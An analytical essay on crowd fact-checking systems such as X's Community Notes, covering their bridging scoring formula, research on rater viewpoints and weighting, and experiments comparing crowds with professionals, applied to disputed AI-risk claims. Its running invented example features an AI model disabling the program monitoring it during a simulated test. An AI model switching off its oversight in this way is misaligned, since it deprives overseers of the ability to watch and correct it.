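# Can Bridging-Based Crowd Fact-Checking Settle Disputed Technical Claims About AI Risk?

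## What bridging-based fact-checking is, and what it is asked to judge here

Bridging-based fact-checking lets social media users, rather than staff or hired experts, write short corrections to posts and decide which ones everybody sees. A correction appears publicly only when users who have usually disagreed in their past ratings agree that it is helpful, so a large bloc of like-minded users cannot publish one on its own. X runs the first large system of this kind, Community Notes. It calls the corrections notes, and the volunteers who write and rate them contributors. Meta, TikTok and Google now run similar systems.

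Many notes deal with matters that a link can clear up, such as an old video presented as new. Claims about AI risk are often harder to check because researchers who have read the same experiment still disagree about what it showed. Whether bridging-based fact-checking can handle such claims depends partly on how it works and partly on what "settling" a claim means.

### The life of a note

To join Community Notes, a person needs six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025), a review of the programme's first four years. Newcomers can only rate notes. Their score rises when a rating matches the status the note eventually receives and falls when it does not. X lets them write notes once the score reaches 5, so they earn that right by anticipating how other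 raters will judge a note.

From then on the contributor may write about any post. Readers can also request a note, and X alerts its most successful writers when a post has drawn enough requests. The form asks whether the post is potentially misleading or not misleading, and a writer who chooses "misleading" ticks reasons from a list. *Request a Note* (2025) reproduces the list, which includes factual errors, doctored images, outdated information, missing context and unverified claims stated as fact. An accurate post can therefore still attract a note for what it left out. According to X's documentation for AI note writers, the automated accounts that propose notes, a note can be up to 280 characters long and must link to a source.

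Every new note starts as "Needs More Ratings", and only contributors can see it. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and a scoring formula discounts the approval that raters' usual viewpoints would explain. If enough approval remains, the note becomes "Helpful" and X displays it under the post. If raters broadly reject it, it becomes "Not Helpful" and stays hidden. Most notes reach neither status. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) counted 1.85 million notes up to January 2025, of which 88.1% were in Needs More Ratings. A note can be there because raters split over it or because too few of them looked at it, and the label doesn't show which.

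A note can also lose its Helpful status after publication, because the algorithm keeps recalculating the status as ratings come in. The Columbia Journalism Review followed a note that refuted a claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine under cover of vitamin B shots. A contributor proposed the note on the day of the post, and it gained Helpful status about three hours later. An account called Shadow of Ezra then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful. After about a day, the note was back in Needs More Ratings. This sequence does not prove that the appeal caused the reversal. Reversals are common, and *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 30.2% of 43,782 displayed notes later lost Helpful status.

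Some contributors use the form to argue that a post needs no note at all, often opening with "NNN", for "note not needed". In a typical example from December 2023, preserved as Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2023), the writer calls the post not misleading and tells people who want to discuss it to leave a comment instead. In another archived note from the same week, an irritated contributor tells "all NNN people" to vote on notes and stop writing them. In January 2025, a contributor used another archived note to explain which tab of the form such arguments belong under. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research that treats the practice as debate inside a moderation tool. The same research found that posts with an NNN note were more likely than others to end up with a published note. Conspicuous, disputed posts probably attract both, so the finding does not show that NNN arguments backfire.

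Readers never see an NNN argument that its author filed as "not misleading". Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, audited X's public scoring code and found a filter that allows only notes calling a post misleading to earn Helpful status. X shows the other notes to raters as additional information, so an NNN note can influence the outcome only by persuading raters to reject a rival note. The filter also excludes notes that confirm a post with evidence. Contributors had classified 19.6% of the 3.1 million notes in the October 2026 data as "not misleading", a category that covers both confirmations and NNN arguments. According to its documentation, X may display such notes in the future.

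This restriction matters for posts about AI. Wack and Warren collected posts that readers had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to verify. Among the technology and AI posts that Grok judged true or false, it judged 55.5% accurate. Grok's verdicts can be wrong, and the researchers sorted posts into topics by keyword, which may have misplaced some. Still, if the figure is roughly right, a large share of the posts readers doubt in this field are accurate, and Community Notes has no way to show readers that they are.

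### From Birdwatch to Meta's Latin American test

*The Making of Community Notes*, a 2024 interview with Baxter, Coleman and others on the team that built the system, dates the idea to the end of 2019. Professional fact-checks often took days and covered few posts. Many users also did not want a technology or media company to decide what was misleading, and Coleman thought this lack of trust was probably the most important problem. Twitter (now X) opened a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021, with 500 people on the first day. Notes appeared only on a separate site, and a note counted as valid if 84% of its raters found it helpful.

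That kind of supermajority doesn't prevent bias when most raters share a political side, and Mohammadi and colleagues report that early contributors favoured notes by their own side. The team building the system tried several replacements, including variants of the method Google uses to rank web pages, before choosing bridging. For some months it showed the resulting notes to about a fifth of the US population. It then released them to everyone under the name Community Notes, in the United States around October 2022 and worldwide around December. The company publishes the code and the ratings, and the team says it has never changed the status of an individual note.

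Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its partnership with professional fact-checkers in the United States and introduce notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It built its system from X's public algorithm, though its raters choose only between "helpful" and "not helpful". As on X, a published note can disappear as ratings come in, until its status locks after two weeks. By September 2026 Meta was reporting more than 1.4 million US contributors and more than 50,000 notes. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, objects that readers can learn little from such totals about whether the notes work. TikTok and Google have also adopted the idea. Selvam and colleagues know of no publicly disclosed bridging algorithm for fact-checking other than those of X and Meta, so outsiders cannot examine how the other two companies define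 agreement.

Those totals accompanied an expansion to Latin America, where Meta began a test in 16 Spanish-speaking countries on 9 September 2026. People there can sign up as contributors, but according to its *Community Notes* page, Meta will publish notes and move away from its fact-checking partners only when it is confident that the feature works well. It has given no date. LatamChequea (2026), a network of 47 fact-checking organisations in the region, asked Meta to let notes complement independent verification, not replace it.

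The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, took the same side the day after the announcement. "We urge Meta not to consider community notes a direct replacement for fact-checking," it wrote in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). This was firmer than its March 2026 advisory opinion, *Community Notes*, which neither endorsed nor opposed the expansion and made no recommendation on whether Meta should keep its fact-checking programme. In that opinion, the Board did warn that slow publication, the small number of published notes and their reliance on outside sources raised serious doubts about how far notes could deal with harmful misinformation. It also advised Meta to hold notes back from countries in crisis or protracted conflict, and from those with a record of large disinformation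 networks.

Fact-checkers have an interest in this advice, since Meta pays many of them. The Board had only a confidential set of summary figures from Meta and reasoned largely from research on X. One of its arguments, which depends on neither point, is that a platform that stops paying for fact-checks may also weaken its notes, because published notes often cite professional fact-checks. On AI risk, the equivalent sources are research papers, company reports and specialists' public comments, and a note can be no better than what its writer finds in them. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) points out that the information needed to check a claim is often not online, and that a professional may have to telephone an expert or a witness to get it.

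### Four kinds of claim about AI risk

A single post about AI risk often contains very different kinds of claims. Suppose a laboratory tests a new model in a simulated office, and someone posts that the model switched off the program monitoring it, that it did so in 37 of 100 runs, that AI systems now resist human control, and that one will escape its developers within two years.

| Kind of claim | In the invented post | Do specialists agree? |
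|---|---|---|
| Event | The model switched off its monitor | Usually, once they can read the logs |
| Measurement | It did so in 37 of 100 runs | Usually, once they can see the method and data |
| Interpretation | AI systems now resist human control | Often not, even with the same data in front of them |
| Forecast | One will escape within two years | No, and nobody can check before the date |

Contested technical claims are those that informed specialists dispute after seeing the same material. Most are interpretations or forecasts. Specialists also argue about events and measurements, but mostly when a company withholds the records, and publishing them tends to end the argument. Publishing the records does not settle disagreements about interpretation. One researcher thinks the instructions pushed the model towards the act, while another thinks the important finding is that the model can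 be pushed so easily. They may also disagree about whether behaviour in a simulated office carries over to a real one. Forecasts involve the same disagreements, plus others about how fast the technology will advance and what precautions people will take.

The line between measurement and interpretation is not always clear. The count of 37 depends on what the experimenters counted as switching off, and if their definition is odd, people will dispute the measurement too. Conversely, specialists would readily agree on some modest interpretations, for instance that 37 in 100 is not the rate to expect in daily use, because the scenario was built to tempt the model.

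X's form has options that fit all four kinds. "Factual error" suits a wrong date or count, "missing context" suits an overdrawn interpretation, and a forecast stated as certain is close to a textbook example of an unverified claim presented as fact. Agreement probably comes more easily on some of these than on others. The interviewer in *The Making of Community Notes* observed that polarised notes tended to be sweeping and successful ones specific. Baxter, asked next whether the algorithm struggles with inherently polarised issues, replied that even people who disagree on most things can often agree on an objective note, such as one saying that a video showed a bombing from two years earlier. That note corrects a claim about an event. A note may also correct one part of a post and appear to refute the rest. If the true count was 27, a note saying so would be accurate, but some readers would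 conclude that the worry about human control was unfounded too.

### Three meanings of "settle"

Settling a claim, in the strongest sense, means identifying the truth. Professional fact-checkers attempt this when they rate a statement true or false. Contributors instead judge whether a note is helpful. Baxter thinks the two are linked because, in his experience, people who disagree strongly with each other tend to agree that a note is helpful only when it is also very accurate. This is plausible for the misdated video, since raters of any party can open the link and look. It is much less plausible for the meaning of an AI experiment, because raters can agree on a note that none of them can check. Augenstein and colleagues attribute to these systems the view that facts themselves are open to consensus and negotiation. That seems to overstate the builders' view, which treats agreement as a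 sign that a note is accurate, not as what makes it accurate.

A note could instead report the state of expert opinion. For example, "Researchers dispute whether this result carries over to ordinary use" may be accurate even while the dispute remains open. But the rating system doesn't identify which raters are experts. Its builders first considered relying on contributors' credentials, then made contributors anonymous and decided that each note should be judged on its text and sources. Meta told the Oversight Board that its algorithm also distinguishes raters only by their past ratings. Such a system can publish a correct summary of expert opinion if the writer cites a good source and lay raters recognise it as one.

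The builders aim only to add context that people on both sides accept. They avoid the phrase "fact check", and the line above a published note on X reads "Readers added context they thought people might want to know". Coleman doubts there is any point in displaying a correct note that people will dismiss as biased. By this standard, a note succeeds if it informs readers who hold different views, even if some facts remain unknown.

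The "sides" here are groups of raters that the algorithm separates by their past ratings, and in practice they tend to follow party politics. A technical expert who advised the Oversight Board remarked that in some countries the main division among raters might be over a football star. Researchers who disagree about an AI experiment may not be divided in any of these ways, so raters on the left and right could both approve a note about the simulated office that every specialist in the dispute would reject.

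For events and measurements, the three meanings usually coincide because the log records what happened, specialists accept the log, and both political sides can verify a note that links to it. The meanings diverge over interpretations. A note saying that the laboratory "told the model to do it" might satisfy raters from every party but misreport what specialists think and leave open whether the model would have done the same without being told to.

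## How the scoring rule decides, and what agreement across viewpoints can prove

To find notes with support across viewpoints, X first has to estimate what each rater's viewpoint is. It does both with one formula, which predicts how a particular rater will rate a particular note:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

"Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The overall mean is the usual level of ratings across the system. The rater intercept corrects for people who are generous or harsh whatever they read. Each rater and each note also has a factor, a position on a line where zero is neutral. The product of the two factors raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept is the approval that the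 other terms leave unexplained, and X bases publication mainly on it.

The software places raters on a line without anyone labeling them left or right. It starts with factors close to zero and repeatedly adjusts all the numbers together to shrink the gap between predicted and actual ratings. Raters who like the same notes end up near each other on the line. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that this line captured the main political divide across 13 countries.

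Most raters have seen only a tiny fraction of all notes, so an unrestricted model would fit chance patterns as if they were viewpoints. X therefore adds a penalty for large values. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings with the same penalties as X's public code: 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. Because the penalty on an intercept is five times the penalty on a factor of the same size, the fit tends to explain approval by viewpoint wherever it can. The penalties stay fixed as ratings accumulate, so they matter most when there are few ratings. A newcomer's factor therefore stays close to zero, like that of a neutral rater.

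### Why the less popular note wins

Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, every rater intercept is 0, and every rater has a factor of either +1 or −1. Two notes are proposed for the same post, and 90% of their raters are on the +1 side.

| | Note intercept | Note factor | Average rating, +1 side | Average rating, −1 side | Average over all raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
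| Note B | 0.41 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Note A has the higher average, but X requires a note intercept of at least 0.40, so only Note B appears under the post. With factors of +1 and −1, the note intercept is the midpoint between the two sides' averages, minus the overall mean, so the size of the majority doesn't affect it here. Note A's intercept is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 whether its supporters make up 90% or 99% of the raters.

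This arithmetic assumes that other notes have already fixed the raters' factors, and it leaves out the penalty. The real system estimates all the factors and intercepts together, and the penalty pulls every intercept slightly towards zero. With the weights above, Note B would score about 0.398 after five ratings and stay hidden. With the same average from fifty ratings, it would score about 0.409.

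Note A doesn't become "Not Helpful" either. A neutral note needs an intercept below −0.05 to get that status, and X lowers the threshold for divisive notes by 0.8 times the size of the note factor, so Note A's intercept would have to fall below −0.37. As long as the two sides keep disagreeing, Note A stays in "Needs More Ratings" however many ratings it collects.

### The other conditions for publication

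X's default threshold is still 0.40, but it is no longer the only test. A note also needs at least five ratings and a factor between -0.5 and 0.5. If the people who reject the note repeatedly choose the same reason, the threshold rises to 0.50. A published note keeps its Helpful status until its score falls 0.01 below its threshold, so a single late rating rarely changes that status.

X also fits the model twice. After the first fit, it drops some raters, including those whose early ratings matched notes' eventual status less than 66% of the time. The second fit, which decides each note's status, therefore relies on raters with a record of agreeing with earlier outcomes.

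According to Andreou and Sirivianos, the production system now adds separate models for particular topics and groups of users, and a "Gaussian" method of combining ratings. The Oversight Board (2025) published a public comment that dates X's pilot of a new scoring method to November 2025 and links it to criticism that notes appear too slowly. All these models still represent each viewpoint as a single number.

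The basic intercept nonetheless accounts for most of X's decisions. Andreou and Sirivianos compared intercepts from their own one-axis fit with those decisions. A randomly chosen published note had a higher intercept than a randomly chosen rejected note 99.3% of the time. The figure drops to 88% when the comparison includes notes still waiting for a verdict, many of which are hidden because of the extra conditions or too few ratings.

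### A disagreement that has nothing to do with party

Note C replies to the invented post about an AI model that switched off its monitor in a simulated office, saying that the laboratory "told the model to do it". Three quarters of raters find this helpful. The remaining quarter think it misses the point, because the experiment was meant to find out how little prompting the model needed. Each opinion is as common on the left as on the right.

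Each political side gives Note C an average of 0.75, so its intercept is 0.75 − 0.30, or 0.45, and X publishes it. The objectors may have an excellent case, but their objection only lowers the average, because the rule protects a minority only along the axis it has learned, which here is political. If the same quarter of raters had all been on one political side, with a factor of −1, the intercept would have been 0.20 and the note would have stayed hidden.

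For any other disagreement, the rule amounts to a supermajority vote. With an assumed overall mean of 0.3, a note needs average approval of 0.70 on each political side, lower than the 84% Birdwatch required in its pilot. The exact figure depends on the assumed mean, but any fixed threshold on the intercept works this way.

A model with a second axis could treat Note C differently. If that axis placed the note's supporters at +1 and its objectors at −1, the fit would give the note a factor of 0.5 on that axis and an intercept of only 0.20. This would apply in practice only if real ratings contain another axis.

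### Evidence for a second axis

Andreou and Sirivianos hid 2% of the ratings, fitted the model with different numbers of axes and checked how well each version predicted the hidden ratings. The typical error was 0.377 with no axis, 0.309 with one and 0.290 with two. A third axis reduced the error by less than 0.001. To test whether the second axis helped only by making the model more flexible, they repeated the fit on randomly shuffled ratings, and the improvement disappeared.

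The meaning of the second axis is less certain. Notes about COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on it, while notes about immigration, which divide raters strongly by party, lie near its middle. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, but they did not measure trust directly and acknowledge that part of the axis may reflect region or language.

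A stricter test supports the existence of a second dimension in raters' viewpoints. Raters' positions were estimated from eight other topics, then used to predict their ratings on COVID and Ukraine. Positions on the second dimension improved the predictions more than positions on the first did, so the second dimension can't be specific to those two topics. But it matched the "trust" axis only weakly, and it matched the political axis just as well. The evidence that a second dimension exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it measures trust.

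At first glance, a note's position on the second axis seems to greatly affect whether it is published. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those nearest the middle of the second axis and only 11.7% of those furthest out. The same rule would still publish Note C despite its split, because a 75–25 split leaves enough approval to meet the publication threshold. A 55–45 split doesn't, and the rule records such a note as mediocre even though many raters strongly support it and many others strongly oppose it.

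Andreou and Sirivianos found that those notes also had low intercepts in the two-axis fit, so adding the second axis would not lead X to show them under its present rule. For the notes furthest out on the second axis, the average intercept was 0.581 with one axis and 0.563 with two, a far smaller change than Note C's drop from 0.45 to 0.20. The second axis lowers an intercept sharply only when one of its camps heavily outnumbers the other among a note's raters, as in the example. Some individual notes could still have such a drop, but the averages don't suggest that this is common.

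Whether X should act on a second axis depends partly on values. X could require agreement across both axes and publish fewer notes, or accept agreement across either one and publish more. In their interview, Baxter and colleagues recalled that COVID was an early test of whether the product could handle a polarising topic. In the 2026 data, X had published 9.0% of notes on COVID and vaccines, compared with 10.85% of all notes and 27.2% of notes about scams. Requiring agreement on both axes would probably lower the COVID figure further.

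Notes on AI and technology do comparatively well. X had published 21.7% of them, and on average they divided raters politically about as little as notes on scams did. But the researchers identified topics by keyword, and their AI list includes "deepfake" and "AI" itself. The category therefore includes notes that only identify an image as AI-generated, which is far easier to check than a claim about what an experiment showed. The category's average position on the second axis is also close to zero, which could mean that raters agree or that notes leaning in opposite directions cancel out.

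The weak third axis also does not rule out a distinct division over AI risk. The AI and technology category contains 42,665 notes, less than 2% of the total, and notes on AI risk can be only part of that. An axis could therefore explain most of the disagreement on those notes and still barely improve predictions for the whole system. Heavy raters also strongly influence which axes emerge, since the most active 1% contribute 23.1% of all ratings. If few of them care about AI risk, the model has little data on who disagrees with whom about it.

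According to its documentation, X keeps one axis to avoid overfitting and expects to add more as the data grow. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, also defend a single axis, because one dimension explains more than 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a reason to doubt that comparison: strong parties can make votes fall along one dimension even when legislators disagree about several separate things.

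Goyal and colleagues report results for a second axis in their appendix. Adding it cut the average squared error on hidden ratings from 0.082 to 0.071. With only ten ratings per note, the two-axis estimates were less reliable, with an error of 0.961 against 0.818 for one axis, but by 160 ratings they were slightly more reliable. These reliability comparisons measure each model against its own later estimate, so they show how fast a score settles, not whether the score is correct. They suggest that a second axis would slow the system down in a note's first hours, when speed matters most.

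### Two proposals for weighting raters

Other researchers would keep the single axis and change how much each rater counts. Goyal and colleagues give every rater a "quality sensitivity" and multiply the note intercept by it:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + (quality sensitivity × note intercept) + (rater factor × note factor)

Every rater's number starts at 1, which reproduces X's formula. It rises for people whose ratings, after subtracting the effect of viewpoint, track the estimated quality of the notes. It falls towards 0 for people who rate at random or purely by party. In a fit to 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, the median rater stayed at about 1, while the lowest 1% fell to 0.48 or less. The trait appears to be stable. When the researchers split each rater's history in half at random, the results from the two halves had a correlation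 of 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings.

On heavily rated notes, this method needed 26–40% fewer ratings than X's formula to reach the same accuracy, again measured as closeness to the model's own later estimate. Goyal and colleagues concede that a consistently wrong model could pass this test by reaching its wrong answer quickly, so they also ran simulations in which they knew each note's true quality. With 30% bad raters, the new method reduced the error from 0.194 to 0.143. That is encouraging, although they generated the simulated ratings from the same kind of equation that their method assumes.

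In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose weighting raters by the stability of their past errors. They want to stop rewarding people for agreeing with the final result, so that a consistent dissenter keeps some influence. Their method fits X's model once and measures how far each rater's ratings usually fall from the predictions. It then fits the model again, dividing each rater's weight by their average squared error. In tests on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, the median error on the following week's ratings fell by 28%, but the mean fell by only 5.7%.

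Goyal and colleagues tested a similar weighting and concluded that it favours the wrong people. A rater who clicks "helpful" on everything or always votes with a party is perfectly predictable. In their data, raters with more extreme political positions received sharply higher weights. Better prediction does little to answer this objection, because the most predictable raters may be those who pay least attention to the notes.

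Neither proposal helps the minority that objects to Note C. The one-axis model predicts that everyone will rate the note 0.75. Supporters rate it 1, an error of 0.25, and objectors rate it 0, an error of 0.75, so the objectors' squared error is nine times as large. If these people had rated only notes like this one, the stability method would give each supporter nine times the weight of each objector and raise the note's intercept from 0.45 to about 0.66. Quality sensitivity also shifts weight toward the supporters, and without its penalty the objectors' weight would drop to zero.

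The effect would be weaker for real raters, who have records on many other subjects. Still, the example shows a limit to the promise that consistent dissenters keep their influence. The formula can account for dissent that follows the learned axis or comes from a rater who is harsh about everything, but it treats any other dissent as error.

Goyal and colleagues consider a domain expert who spots a flaw that most raters miss. They say the expert's ratings gain weight once later ratings agree with them, provided the truth spreads through the network. That may well happen when someone posts the logs of an experiment. But logs don't resolve a dispute over interpretation, so raters may never come to agree with the expert, whose ratings keep losing weight.

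### When agreement between opponents is evidence

The usual argument for trusting a crowd goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each person has a 60% chance of judging a claim correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98% of the time. If that chance is only 40%, the majority in the group of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. Goyal and colleagues note that the theorem's assumptions, which include equal competence and independence, rarely hold where politics is involved.

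Bridging is meant to deal with one violation of independence, the errors that people share because they belong to the same side. Suppose a note flatters the left. Left-wing raters approve it 90% of the time if it is accurate and 80% of the time if it is not, while right-wing raters approve it 50% and 10% of the time. Someone who starts out thinking the note is as likely to be accurate as not should raise that probability from 50% to about 56% after two approvals from the left, but to about 85% after one from each side. The right-wing rater's approval provides most of the evidence because that rater had a motive to look for faults and approved anyway.

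This reasoning holds only if the opponents can find the fault. A right-wing rater who cannot tell an accurate account of an AI experiment from a distorted one will approve both equally often, so the approval is no evidence of accuracy. If raters approve a neat but false explanation 80% of the time and a true but complicated one only 60% of the time, each approval is evidence that the note is false. The scoring formula does not correct for this, because anything both sides like about a note raises its intercept, including a clear style, a respectable link or a shared misconception.

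Many raters may believe, for example, that software does only what its makers tell it to do, so "told the model to do it" would sound right to people of any party. Balancing the two sides would not correct this mistake, because it is unrelated to politics.

Errors also stop being independent when raters rely on the same information. If 101 people form their opinion of an experiment from one news article, and the article has a 60% chance of being right, the majority also has a 60% chance of being right. The formula doesn't account for this and would treat the 101 ratings as separate pieces of evidence.

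In September 2022, X began scoring raters by how well their ratings match final statuses, which may further weaken their independence. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings from before and after the change and found that raters in the political minority had moved towards the majority. The minority's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between political alignment and ratings dropped from 0.79 to 0.53.

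People trying to guess the outcome would produce this pattern, but the cause is hard to establish because Community Notes opened to the whole United States at about the same time, and X also relaxed its definition of a helpful note. Following the same people keeps newcomers' own ratings out of the comparison, but the new kinds of notes those people were rating could still have affected the results.

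Alimohammadi and colleagues also model conformity, treating each rating as a weighted average of the rater's private opinion and the outcome the rater expects. If all raters report their private opinions, X's formula recovers each note's underlying helpfulness as the numbers of raters and notes grow. But if raters shade their ratings towards the expected outcome, the formula gives a wrong value for at least some notes, however much data it has. For example, if the objectors to Note C expect it to succeed and choose "somewhat helpful" as a compromise, its average rises from 0.75 to 0.875 and its intercept from 0.45 to 0.575, although nobody has changed their mind. Even when raters report their private opinions, the formula measures only what they find helpful, which is the same as accuracy only if they can judge accuracy.

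A note that corrects the count of runs from 37 to 27 and links to the log meets these conditions. Raters who want the post to be true have a reason to count carefully, so their approval of the note is good evidence that the correction is right.

Approval from both parties adds little support for Note C, because neither party has a particular reason to want it to fail. The researchers who interpret the experiment differently do have such a reason.

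## Controlled experiments on crowds, notes and readers

Researchers have tested whether laypeople can judge accuracy by giving them and professional fact-checkers the same claims and comparing the answers. Other experiments measure whether readers of existing notes trust them, change their minds or share less. Most of this work dates from 2021 to 2024, before Meta and TikTok introduced notes.

### Small crowds and professional fact-checkers

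The best-known comparison is *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* by Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021). They took 207 news articles that Facebook's software had selected for checking and recruited 1,128 Americans online. Each person saw the headline and opening sentence of 20 articles and rated how true, accurate and unbiased each one seemed, spending about 36 seconds per article. Half the participants also saw the publisher's web domain. Three professional fact-checkers read all 207 articles in full and researched them.

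The researchers then drew random groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and measured the correlation between each group's average ratings and the professionals' average. A correlation of 1 means two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. When people could see the publisher, the correlation was 0.58 for groups of eight and 0.66 for groups of 22. The professionals correlated with one another at 0.62 on average, so Allen and colleagues concluded that a small, balanced crowd can match them.

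That comparison slightly favors the crowd, because an average of three people's ratings contains less individual error than one person's and is easier to correlate with. If every pair of professionals correlates at 0.62, a similar fourth professional should correlate at about 0.72 with the average of the other three. The crowd's 0.66 is slightly lower, but still strong for people who had read only a headline and a sentence.

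The three professionals often disagreed with one another. They could rate an article true, misleading or false, or say they were not sure. All three gave the same verdict on 49.3% of the articles, and two of the three agreed on another 42.0%. On the remaining 8.7%, or 18 articles, each gave a different answer. Their ratings correlated at 0.69 on non-political articles and only 0.56 on political ones. The researchers discussed the disagreements with them in a trial round and found reasoned differences, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause. Four journalists later rated the same articles, and their ratings correlated at 0.67, which is hardly better.

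Professional fact-checkers agree more when the question is coarser. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared how The Washington Post and PolitiFact had rated false and misleading statements by Donald Trump. The two outlets reached nearly the same overall verdicts but agreed only moderately on how deceptive each statement was.

"Accuracy" in such experiments therefore means agreement with professionals who sometimes disagree with each other. On the 102 articles where the professionals in Allen and colleagues' study were unanimous, crowds rated a randomly chosen true article above a randomly chosen untrue one at least 90% of the time. On the 105 articles where the professionals split, crowds did so 74–78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The split articles may be harder for everyone. But the majority of a split panel is also sometimes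 wrong, and a crowd that rated such an article correctly would be scored as wrong.

The articles mostly contained claims about events and measurements. Facebook had supplied 796 articles, and the researchers removed 299 because the headline and opening sentence contained no claim of fact. The 105 articles that split the fact-checkers are the closest that any of these experiments comes to contested claims, but those fact-checkers were generalists, not specialists in the subject. The researchers assigned articles to the crowd at random, whereas contributors to Community Notes choose what to rate. Allen and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to that design.

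### A tendency to believe

Crowds look less reliable in *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks* (Draws, La Barbera and colleagues, 2022), which collected 2,200 judgements from American crowd workers on 180 political statements that PolitiFact or the Australian broadcaster ABC had already checked. On a scale from −1 (false) through 0 (in between) to 1 (true), the workers rated statements 0.33 higher on average than the experts did, and they accepted misleading claims more readily.

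Workers overrated statements more when they liked the speaker (a correlation of 0.25), and more confident workers made larger errors. The researchers had expected people with a strong belief in science to do better. Their main analysis suggested the opposite, but the link was negligible when they looked at belief in science on its own, so the evidence is weak either way.

These results are compatible with those of Allen and colleagues, because correlation depends on which articles a crowd rates higher than others, and a crowd that rates them all too generously can still score well. The earlier data even show a hint of the same generosity, as the best cut-off for calling an article true was slightly above the midpoint of the scale.

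X's formula would cancel leniency that applied equally to every note, but not extra leniency towards notes that merely sound plausible. Draws and colleagues tested politicians' statements, not notes, so it is still unknown whether raters make the same mistake with notes. They also did not report separate results for events, measurements, interpretations and forecasts.

### What notes do to belief and sharing

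Twitter's own researchers ran the first large experiments on readers, reported in *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022). In April 2022 they surveyed Twitter users who were not contributors. They randomly showed people a post either alone or with a note, then asked whether they agreed with a statement summarising the post's main claim. The survey used 46 notes that had scored at least 0.30 under the bridging formula, so some fell short of the 0.40 needed for publication.

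People who saw a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's claim. In absolute terms, agreement among political independents fell from about 27% to about 19% in the researchers' model. Across all respondents, the share who strongly disagreed with the claim rose from 29% to 44%. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, even though 78% of Democrats and only 48% of Republicans found the notes helpful.

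An earlier wave, in December 2021, compared ways of choosing notes. Notes that the bridging method selected reduced agreement by 41%, while notes that won an 84% supermajority reduced it by 22%. The two methods chose notes on different posts, so differences between the posts may explain some of the gap.

When the researchers asked whether the post itself was accurate, notes made no significant difference to the answers. The researchers suspect that many readers accept a specific correction but still feel that the post expresses a larger truth. A reader of the invented AI post might accept that the model switched off its monitor in 27 runs, not 37, and still believe that AI systems resist human control. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since the larger claim doesn't depend on the exact count.

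The survey could not show how inaccurate notes affect readers. The researchers began the April wave with 103 high-scoring notes and removed three because they contained factual errors on matters of broad public interest. This protected participants, but it meant they saw only notes that the researchers had vetted. The researchers also measured "informing" readers as a fall in agreement with the post, so a persuasive but wrong note on a sound post would count as a success.

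The live test measured users' behaviour from late July to late September 2022, while Twitter showed published notes to some American users and hid them from a control group. In the three consecutive fortnights reported, people who could see the notes liked the annotated posts 28–34% less often per view and retweeted them 28–30% less often. In the fortnight with the most views, they retweeted the posts on 0.30% of views, compared with 0.42% in the control group.

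These figures leave out all sharing that happened before a note appeared. They also don't show that people believed the posts less, because some may just have been reluctant to share a post with a visible correction under it. Both the survey and the live test used posts that contributors had chosen to annotate, whatever the subject, and the researchers did not separate the results by kind of claim.

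### Notes, labels and who wrote them

Before community notes, platforms often attached a warning label with no explanation to misleading posts. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, compared such labels with notes. They showed 1,810 Americans 36 real posts each from X, half of them misleading. A control group saw the posts alone. Each of the other groups saw every misleading post with one kind of fact-check: a label crediting expert fact-checkers, the same label crediting community fact-checkers, or a real published note. The last three columns of the table give differences from the control group, in points on a 100-point scale.

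| Shown with misleading posts | Trust in the check (0 to 1) | Misleading posts seemed more misleading by | Accurate posts seemed less misleading by | Overall gain in telling them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert label | 0.59 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Community label | 0.57 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Community note | 0.63 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

People trusted notes most, but they trusted the community label slightly less than the expert one, so the advantage of notes seems to come from their explanations rather than from a preference for fellow users over experts. Notes' advantage over the expert label was smallest, at 2.3 points, among Trump supporters reading a correction of a post that favoured their side.

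The difference between notes and expert labels in the final column is not statistically significant. Labels increased trust in the unmarked posts more than notes did, and that trust was justified in this experiment because every misleading post carried a fact-check. On X, most proposed notes never appear, so readers who treat a missing note as a good sign will often be wrong.

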